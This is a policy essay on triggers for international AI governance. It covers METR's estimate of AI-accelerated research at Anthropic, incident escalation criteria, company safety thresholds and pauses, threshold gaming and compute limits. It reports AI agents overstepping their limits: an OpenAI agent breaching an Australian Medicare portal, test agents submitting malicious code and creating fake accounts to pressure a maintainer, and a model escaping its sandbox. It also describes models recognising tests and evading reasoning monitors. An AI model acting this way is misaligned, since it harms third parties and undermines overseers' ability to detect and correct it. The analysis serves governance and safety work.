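Even a precise score doesn't show how likely a disaster is. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a reactor accident by breaking it down into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point out that this method requires knowing in advance how a system can fail. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail, and the paper, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no consensus on how best to model the risk.

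A test might therefore show that a model breaks into a practice network in six out of ten attempts, but not how likely the model is to cause a blackout. States can still agree to act when a model reaches that success rate. The threshold would be a convention, like a speed limit, and a government that dislikes a test result could always argue that it doesn't prove danger.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

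The most detailed public evidence on automated research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

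The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from every developer lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which could explain the drop.

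METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of it. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

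Suppose a treaty had set its threshold at twice the earlier pace. The central estimate of 1.9 falls just short, but the confidence interval extends well above and well below 2, so a panel could defend either answer. Anthropic's own reporting had already raised a similar problem. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public wording would fit 1.2 as well as 1.97, and a government deciding whether to prepare for a pause would want to know which it was.

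METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But METR thinks those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The public learned of that view only when the review appeared, 113 days after 15 July, the date for which the August report described the situation. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, it made as much progress in those 113 days as it would have made in more than seven months at the old pace.

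Outsiders would have struggled to reach this estimate on their own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could see a jump when Anthropic's Mythos arrived but otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased internal models are included. Ryan Greenblatt, a well-informed safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

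Surveying a company's staff is not a good substitute for measurement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. People are also poor judges of how much AI helps them. In an earlier METR experiment, described by the mathematics education site 3Blue1Brown, software developers expected AI tools to cut their task time by 24 per cent, but took 19 per cent longer with them. The slowdown is out of date, because the experiment used tools from early 2025 and today's are far better, but the developers' misjudgement is still a good reason to measure.

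### Changes in human oversight

As AI does more of the work, people may stop checking it properly long before anything goes wrong. A decline in oversight could therefore be the earliest warning sign, but also one of the hardest to define.

Each Anthropic engineer's output, measured in lines of code, has risen eightfold since 2024. Claude, the company's AI model, writes much of the additional code, and the engineer directs and reviews it. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. The rise is more worrying for oversight, because even if engineers spend twice as long on review as they did in 2024, they have a quarter of the time for each line. They may have good tools to help them, including other AI models, but then the company is relying on AI to check AI, while its records would still show that a person had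 approved every change.

A more useful indicator would test the oversight itself. Inspectors could plant violations and count how many the company's monitoring catches, as the release condition in the invented five-state agreement requires. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks on a broadly similar exercise inside OpenAI. They found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal AI agents, as it existed up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, although Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

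Such tests require the company's permission, and their results go out of date quickly because companies keep changing their agents and monitoring. There is also no agreed level at which weaker oversight becomes dangerous. A laboratory that misses half of the planted violations while its agents only fix spelling mistakes is probably in less danger than one that misses a tenth while its agents train new models.

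### Deciding which incidents count

Incidents are easier to explain to a minister than an index of benchmarks, but they give early warning only if someone reports the small ones. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, designed eight criteria for deciding which incidents need an international response. An assessor works through them in order:

1. Causation: did AI help to cause the incident?
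2. Scope: do existing rules exclude it, for example because it is military?
3. Immediate escalation: did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights get out, or did the developer lose control?
4. Pattern: does it share a root cause with earlier incidents, so that the assessor should judge them together?
5. Harm: has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and is it severe or catastrophic?
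6. Spread: does containing it require several countries to coordinate?
7. Irreversibility: has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Near miss: did a narrowly averted incident reveal a fault that other systems or countries share?

The result is "escalate", meaning countries need to coordinate; "alert", meaning they should share information or offer help; or "discard", meaning no international response is needed. Anything that meets criterion 3 goes straight to escalation, even if nobody has been hurt. Severe harm that crosses borders also leads to escalation, while a near miss normally leads to an alert.

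Gomez and colleagues tried the criteria on ten publicly reported cases. Five qualified as "escalate": a state-sponsored espionage campaign that used Claude, large numbers of sexualised deepfakes made with the chatbot Grok, psychological harm among chatbot users, a group of influence campaigns funded by Russian military intelligence, and a Russian-linked network that planted disinformation for AI models to learn from. Two qualified as alerts. In one, researchers found an exposed database belonging to Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. In the other, a coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

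The remaining three cases did not meet the criteria. Nobody had confirmed that AI played a part in an alleged plot to use the poison ricin. The Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets fell outside the scope. The last case was OpenAI's alleged failure to alert the authorities to violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. It did not qualify because AI had not caused the attack. This follows from the rules, but it is awkward for anyone designing a trigger, because reporting systems exist to prevent such failures to pass on a warning.

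The paper identifies four design flaws that lead rules to miss incidents, and finds them in laws including the European Union's AI Act and SB 53, California's law on frontier AI:

- **Waiting for harm.** Most of the reporting duties in both laws begin only after harm has occurred.
- **Judging incidents one at a time.** Users of Grok made about 6,700 deepfakes an hour at the peak. Each image might count as moderate harm, but together they were severe.
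- **Setting thresholds that nobody can test.** A developer has no way to measure "serious harm to a person's health" from its own data. California's numbers are clear but very high, at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage.
- **Treating a continuing harm as a single event.** OpenAI has reported that around 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. This has no start or end, so a rule about events either raises the alarm permanently or never does.

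For the last of these, Gomez and colleagues suggest that AI companies copy banks, which expect some fraud and escalate when losses rise beyond an agreed tolerance. The companies would report when the rate of a harm changed abnormally. This would first require a common definition of the harm and enough data to know what rate is normal.

Waiting for harm is most dangerous when control is lost. Suppose someone steals a model that can help design a biological weapon. The developer may notice the theft within hours but can't see what the thieves do next. Months later, a hospital may see the first patients without knowing that AI was involved. By the time anyone connects the two, nobody can retrieve the copies. Gomez and colleagues therefore want a trigger to fire before harm is confirmed when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no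 single organisation can see both the danger and the damage. Health rules already work this way for a few diseases, such as smallpox, where a government must report even one case.

Such a list has to stay short, because many thefts and escapes will turn out to be harmless, and governments that receive an urgent alert every week will stop treating the alerts as urgent.

Better criteria are not enough without agreed definitions and data. "Loss of developer control", for example, can't trigger a response until states agree on what it means and companies record the events that would qualify. Gomez and colleagues also describe a "detection asymmetry", in which developers see most dangers first but have the least incentive to report them. This is their main argument for making reports compulsory.

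The stress test covers only ten cases, and Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge them differently. Two of the escalations relied heavily on judgement. Neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached "severe" in any single category of the harm scale, but both were escalated after the assessors considered each case's combined effect across categories. Every case was already public, so the test shows how the criteria sort known incidents but not how many incidents would never reach an assessor.

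### Two incidents from the summer of 2026

The breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows how long an incident can go unreported. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, got into the portal on 19 June, Australian time.

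OpenAI's security team had recorded its agent's breach of an Australian Medicare portal by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The company found the breach while reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs, a review it began after the Hugging Face incident in July, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. It wrote to a public inbox for security tips, and the agency's staff didn't see the message until the following afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. The government made it public on 24 September, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026).

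OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The invented convening rule, with its limit of 24 hours from the company's discovery, would have brought the notice forward by four weeks, to 13 August. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, about two-thirds of the delay, because OpenAI itself didn't yet know. Those 54 days are also evidence about human oversight at OpenAI that summer. A treaty that relies on incidents therefore needs a minimum standard of monitoring inside companies as well as a reporting deadline.

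The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) dealt with its own incident much faster. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that on 28 July AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a cybersecurity test. According to Cyber Daily, it began investigating within an hour, ended the tests and published a report a week later. In 10 of 122 runs, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI (2026) later wrote that in the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm.

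AISI's task was easier in one respect, since it was watching 122 runs rather than billions. It also had less reason to withhold its findings than a company with a product to sell.

The table runs both incidents through the eight criteria. It is an illustration, not a judgement that Gomez and colleagues made.

| Criterion | Medicare breach | UK test |
|---|---|---|
| Causation | Yes | Yes |
| Scope | Included, unless the rules exempt a company's internal exercises | Included, unless the rules exempt safety tests |
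| Immediate escalation | Unclear. OpenAI had not authorised the breach and didn't know about it for weeks | Unclear. The agents went beyond the test, but AISI was able to stop them |
| Pattern | Probably. OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems the same summer | Possibly. Another agent had already targeted a software maintainer |
| Harm | Low. OpenAI found no evidence of access to patients' records | None found |
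| Spread | An American company and an Australian system, but the intrusion was over before anyone found it | American models and British testers, who contained it themselves |
| Irreversibility | No known permanent damage | No known permanent damage |
| Near miss | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Alert, or escalate if this was a loss of control | Alert, or escalate if this was a loss of control |

Both outcomes depend on what "loss of developer control" means. If it includes any serious act that the developer neither wanted nor noticed, the Medicare breach warrants international coordination. If it means that nobody can switch the system off, neither incident does. Existing laws might not have required anyone to report either incident, since most of their duties depend on harm.

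The conditions of the UK test are a good reason not to order an international pause on this evidence alone, but they don't rule out an alert, which only asks governments to share information. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told them what they must not do online. Mythos 5 also often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. But Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the scenario in simulation and found that the model gave invalid reasons for this belief. It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, and recommend that testers treat such conduct as important evidence even when a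 model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

### What an international body could have known

If an international body had begun work at the start of June 2026 with access only to public information, by the end of August it would have known about the UK test and Anthropic's statement that the speed-up was "not yet" a factor of two. It would not have known about the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had already recorded, or that Anthropic's private estimate was close to 2. It would have learned of the breach in late September and of METR's estimate in November.

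Giving the body the access METR had would have helped, and would not have required many people. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks comes to about 27 person-weeks. Repeating that every three months at ten companies would take around 1,100 person-weeks a year, or roughly 25 full-time staff. Recruiting people with the right skills would be hard, but the cost would be trivial compared with what the companies spend.

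The terms of access are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated purpose was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The evidence METR saw but could not describe publicly included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing, though they still have to trust METR.

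There are reasons to trust METR's review. METR took no payment from Anthropic, although it used the company's models for free, and it published criticism of the company's risk report. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work. But METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Midway through the project, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. An inspector whose access depends on the company's goodwill can't insist on such a check, so an international body would need national laws that oblige companies to open their records.

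Even then, Anthropic's reason for the redactions would apply more strongly to a body that reports to rival governments. An account of how AI speeds up research also shows others how to do it, and an inspector from a rival state might share it with their government. The body could let its inspectors see everything but send governments only the finding and a list of the kinds of evidence withheld. A Chinese minister might then have to halt training runs in China because of evidence about an American company that no Chinese official had seen. If Chinese inspectors were on the team, the minister could ask them whether the finding was sound, but Anthropic would be showing a rival country's officials the material it would not let METR publish.

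## Do thresholds hold when developers reach them?

No international AI trigger has yet been tested, so it is unknown whether anyone would act on a finding that every government accepted. The only ongoing trial of AI triggers is in companies' frontier safety frameworks, which have included thresholds since 2023. Some of the companies' models have now reached or neared one. A company can act more easily than a group of states because it doesn't need a rival's consent. But it is also freer to do nothing, since hardly anyone outside the company can make it act.

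### Three definitions of the same danger

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The table compares the thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version effective 8 July 2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
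|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or AI progress doubles, plausibly in large part because of automation | A superhuman research agent, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | AI speeds up AI progress substantially, or could do all the work of a Google AI research team at similar cost |
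| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What must follow | Security, monitoring and alignment projects, and a public risk report with outside review | A halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a written safety argument before release or large-scale internal use |
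| If rivals do less | No firm duty to delay, unless Anthropic has a clear lead | OpenAI may adjust its requirements | Google DeepMind may not adopt the measures |

The companies set different thresholds for how much automation speeds up AI progress. If automation had tripled the pace, Anthropic would be over its threshold, OpenAI would be well short of its threshold of a fivefold speed-up, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether three times is "substantial". States would have to choose one figure, and each company would presumably lobby for its own.

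Anthropic's doubling is also a bigger jump than it sounds, because it is defined as two years of ordinary progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together multiply a model's effective training by 9 in an ordinary year, doubling the pace multiplies it by 81 (9 × 9), not 18.

At all three companies, insiders make the finding. OpenAI's leaders can reject the safety group's recommendations, although a board committee oversees those leaders. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the decision only when it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway.

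### What became of the promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was an if-then commitment. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

The October 2024 version kept the promise but changed one of the thresholds and how Anthropic would test for them. An AI model's ability to survive and copy itself had been a threshold that automatically required stronger protections. It became a "checkpoint" that prompted more testing and faster preparation of those protections, because Anthropic had decided that the ability, at the level it first chose, did not need them. Anthropic also replaced tests fixed in advance with a requirement to argue that each model was far enough from a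 threshold. This gave the company more freedom over the tests but also put the burden of proof on it.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general promise. Its policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic adds that this situation had not yet arisen.

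In the 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, the nearest equivalent to today's research threshold required security good enough to stop a hostile state from stealing the model's weights. The rewrite moved that standard to the recommendations for the industry. Within nine months of the rewrite, in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the research threshold. If its security fell short of the standard at that point, the old rule would have required a pause, while the new one requires the company to discuss the shortfall in a risk report.

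OpenAI has kept more of its original promise, at least on paper. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* summarises the December 2023 version, which limited both the release and the development of models according to their risk. The 2025 version still requires a halt at the highest risk level, called Critical. But when OpenAI published it, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind sets fewer conditions, saying only that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

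Clauses like these make each company's threshold depend on what the others do. If three companies will each stop only when the other two do, they may all stop or all continue, and their policies don't settle which. An international agreement could settle it. Anthropic's policy restores a duty to delay when the company has strong evidence that every rival with a comparable model can show that catastrophic risk is contained. Treaty inspections are probably the most plausible source of such evidence. But the duty depends on every such rival, so a single one outside the treaty could cancel it.

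In April 2026 Anthropic revised its promises and made some of them stronger. It gave the Trust power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and its risk reports must now disclose each redaction. Over three years, revisions have expanded the duties to publish and explain but weakened the duty to stop.

### Pauses that a threshold required, and pauses that it didn't

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have taken costly action for safety reasons, but a written threshold required only some of it.

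| Date | Action | Reason | Did a written threshold require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections | It can't rule out that the model would give dangerous help with weapons | Yes, though no pause was due |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI slows work on its Astra model | It can't rule out a Critical level of hacking ability | Yes |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | The Hugging Face incident and the Astra results | Partly |
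| 20 September to 1 October 2026 | OpenAI stops training and evaluating its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | No |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its research threshold | The progress it expects from future models | Yes, for reports and safety projects, but not for a pause |
| 30 November 2026 | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks in pre-training its next model | To improve security and alignment | No |

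In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which guard against theft of the model's weights and against its use for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In its announcement, Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule this out as it had with earlier models. Because the burden of proof was on the company, this doubt was enough to require the protections. They were ready, so the episode doesn't show whether Anthropic would have held the model back if they had not been.

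Google DeepMind took a milder precaution the same year. It reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off the company's early warning for hacking ability without reaching the critical level, and said it would test more often and speed up its work on protections.

OpenAI's response to its Astra model is the best evidence so far that a written threshold can slow a company down. OpenAI's Critical level for hacking describes a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. After preliminary tests, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company said it would slow development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required, and pause internal activities that did not meet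 stricter security rules. OpenAI had started to act 25 days before its *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on 1 September.

Still, OpenAI slowed down where its framework says "halt". The company could reply that the finding was provisional, and that the framework only requires it to specify safeguards before continuing, which might take a few days. A treaty with this wording would be open to the same dispute.

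Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold alone would have led OpenAI to pause in August. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model (not Astra) escaped its sandbox, the sealed-off environment where developers test it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both this incident and Astra's results. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI was also rewriting the framework itself, and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing costs.

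The September pause covered more work, lasted 11 days, and followed an accident. OpenAI's framework sets thresholds for what a model can do, not for failures to contain it, so the company had to decide for itself when to stop and when to resume. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a new review before a model moves from research to use by staff. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI now monitors all internal use in which a model has access to tools.

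OpenAI says that stopping put it at a competitive disadvantage. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that the company has since asked for shared thresholds at which developers would have to show that their safeguards work before going further. The first check would cover how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI has not proposed a value for the threshold or explained how a company would pass.

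When Anthropic met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, it issued a statement instead of stopping. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company told investors in a filing on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November that it had met it, because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. The policy allows this, since it covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects. This is sensible because the research behind a faster trend is already over by the time benchmark scores reveal it. But outsiders can't check the company's expectations. The filing does not identify the future models, the speed-up or the date, and METR had to leave Anthropic's forecasts out of its published assessment.

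Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to several ambitious projects, such as logging all critical AI development and using AI to search the logs for sabotage. It had completed at least one of these projects before meeting the threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards on 6 October, nearly three months early. The policy contains no general requirement to pause at this threshold, and pausing would be very expensive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original prospectus as saying that the company will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, and that it will not slow frontier AI development on its own.

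Three weeks after the threshold statement, Amodei nevertheless announced the delay to pre-training and said that no incident had prompted it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about one-twentieth of the delay's length. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which probably explains much of why the estimated effect was so small. An international pause that stopped only large training runs might achieve almost as little, so the wider list of banned activities in the invented five-state agreement would matter more than the length of the pause.

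Six episodes at two companies are a small sample, and most of the information about them came from the companies themselves. The episodes suggest that written thresholds can make a company act before anyone is hurt, particularly when it has to prove that a model is safe. Both stops whose length is known were short, and an accident contributed to each.

### How a threshold can fail while the danger stays

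Threshold gaming means avoiding a trigger without reducing the danger. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company is doing it deliberately, and honest mistakes can have the same effect.

The simplest way for a threshold to fail is for the developer to redefine it. Anthropic has revised its threshold for AI research at least four times since adding it in October 2024. The latest revision took effect on 8 July 2026, and METR thinks the company had plausibly crossed the threshold by 15 July. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, but AI's help has restored it to that earlier pace. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but the revised threshold isn't met because progress is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold exists to catch runaway improvement, and that such a trend might stay level. That is reasonable, but AI would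 still be doing a great deal of the research, and people could lose track of it just as easily as if progress were speeding up.

Anthropic also changed its ASL-3 protections on 14 May 2025, eight days before activating them, by removing sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves its security had to stop. It reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that terrorists were more likely to get help by jailbreaking a publicly available one. This may be correct, but a treaty inspector would want to know why the company reached that view just before the protections took effect. Outside rules don't prevent such changes. Jackson and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the company commitments made in Seoul all recommend risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined.

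A company can also test late or weakly. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists, among the features these policies share, an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. If testers fail to do this, the model's score will be too low. Anthropic (2026) reports on its policy page that, in the policy's first year, one round of tests was three days late and some tests left out basic techniques for getting a model to do its best. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six so that its staff would not have to rush. If the pace of AI progress doubles, however, a six-month gap would contain a year of progress at the ordinary pace.

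Any numerical threshold gives a developer a reason to stay just under it. In the five-state agreement, a model that scores 59 per cent is about as dangerous as one that scores 60, but only the second can trigger a halt across the industry. Small differences can matter a great deal even when nobody is cheating. METR's figure was 1.97, against Anthropic's threshold of 2. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

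Rules that apply at release don't cover models that a company keeps for itself. OpenAI's framework bars the release of a model at High, its second-highest level, until safeguards are good enough, but it requires the company to protect a model during development only at Critical, the highest level. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, but it has no deadline for making that determination. These gaps matter most for automated AI research, because a company can use a model it never sells to build the next one.

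The last problem, that a model may behave better when it recognises a test, can arise even when the developer acts in good faith. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, published in November 2026, OpenAI reported that the model showed more signs than its predecessor of knowing when it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning, which weakens one of the main ways to catch a model that behaves differently under test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10 per cent of real tasks, but recognises four out of five tests and behaves well in those. Testers would see it misbehave only 2 per cent of the time, and a trigger set at 5 per cent would not fire. Passing a test is therefore much weaker evidence of safety than the score suggests, though failing one is still good evidence of danger.

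### What a limit of 10²⁶ operations would miss

Compute thresholds avoid the problem of models recognizing when they are being tested, since a model can't change how much compute was used to train it. They also suit legal rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with laws such as the EU's AI Act, follows legal compute thresholds, while the company's Preparedness Framework doesn't depend on them.

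A compute threshold can miss the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that the company used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. A threshold of 10²⁶, the figure in President Biden's executive order, would not have covered any of those models. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high, so a government relying on those estimates could have wrongly believed that its threshold covered them.

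A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models each year as algorithms improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times more efficient annually. At that rate, a developer who stays within 10²⁶ operations can, after t years, train a model that would have needed 10²⁶ × 6ᵗ operations when the limit was set.

| Years after the limit is set | What 10²⁶ operations achieve, in operations at the starting efficiency | Limit needed to stay equally strict |
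|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 6 × 10²⁶ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10²⁷ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

If efficiency rises sixfold a year, then after two years the limit permits a model that would originally have needed 36 times as much computation as allowed. At this rate, what the limit permits doubles about every four and a half months. The rate is uncertain. If efficiency rose only threefold a year, the limit would become nine times looser in two years, and if it rose tenfold, a hundred times looser. AI that speeds up research on algorithms would increase the rate.

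Lowering the limit to match would bring in much smaller developers. About 360 H100 chips, worth some $11 million, could perform 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in three months, going by the hardware figures in MIRI's draft treaty. Regularly revising the limit would therefore confirm Sacks's worry about start-ups.

### Remedies and their costs

Relying on several indicators makes a trigger harder to game. Suppose each of three indicators catches 80 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm 5 per cent of the time. If any one of them is enough to activate the trigger, it catches 99 per cent of dangers, but false alarms rise to 14 per cent. If two of the three must agree, it catches 90 per cent, and false alarms fall below 1 per cent. These figures assume that the indicators fail independently, but three tests would not fail independently if a model recognised them all as tests. At least one indicator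 should therefore be something other than a test, such as the measured pace of research or the company's incident records. With three indicators, states would have to negotiate three definitions instead of one, and would need access to more of each company's data.

Outside testers have less reason than developers do to test weakly. Anthropic already promises a full outside review when a risk report covers a model past its research threshold and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in the company. But reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board, after the chief executive has approved it, and have 30 days to comment. Under an international trigger, the review would have to come before the decision, so companies would wait longer to use new models and would have to share more confidential information with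 outsiders.

Scheduled revision would keep thresholds up to date, but each revision is a chance to weaken them. Anthropic can publish a new version of its policy on the day that version takes effect. A treaty could apply stricter definitions at once and looser ones only to models whose training starts at least six months later, so that no company could loosen the rule for a model it was already testing. Compute limits could fall automatically unless the parties agreed otherwise. With efficiency rising sixfold a year, revisions every two months would each have to cut the limit by about a quarter. If progress slowed, the automatic cuts would start to catch harmless models, and states would have to agree to stop the cuts.

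Safety margins allow for tests that come late or underestimate a model's capabilities. Under its first policy, Anthropic would repeat its tests whenever a model's effective training had grown fourfold, and the tests were supposed to raise the alarm at one-sixth of the effective training needed to reach the dangerous level. A model that passed would therefore need more than six times its effective training to reach that level, and at least 1.5 times at the next test. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in 2024 because it could not predict capabilities well enough to justify a precise margin, and it admitted that its tests in one area had never been designed to establish that margin. Margins also keep developers from using some models that would have turned out to be safe, and they last for less time as progress speeds up. If better algorithms alone increase effective training sixfold a year,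 a sixfold margin lasts a year. If that progress doubled in Anthropic's sense, with two years' progress made in one, the margin would last six months.

Secret tests stop developers from preparing a model for particular questions, though the model may still recognise that it is being tested. If a company fails a test and is ordered to stop, it will ask to see the tasks, since a badly written one could have caused the failure, and a fair appeal would have to let the company see them. The test would then no longer be secret, so the testers need a second set of tasks ready before they announce the first result.

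## What pandemic emergencies show about false and late alarms

Public health has a longer record of alarms than AI companies' frameworks, which have been in use for about three years and have produced only a handful. The International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty in force since 2007 that binds almost every country, allow the Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) to declare a public health emergency of international concern. Directors-General have done so at least nine times, sometimes months late and once, according to critics, over a disease that turned out to be mild. Much like a convening trigger, a declaration brings experts together and produces advice, and each government then decides what to do.

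### From the first patient to an alarm

The process begins in the country where people fall ill. Annex 2 of the regulations contains four questions that officials there must ask about any event that might matter abroad. PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas, lists them in its guidance. In slightly simpler words, they are:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
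- Is there a real risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a real risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the country must notify WHO. The last question oddly treats fear of other countries' reactions as grounds for reporting, though that fear usually discourages the affected country from doing so.

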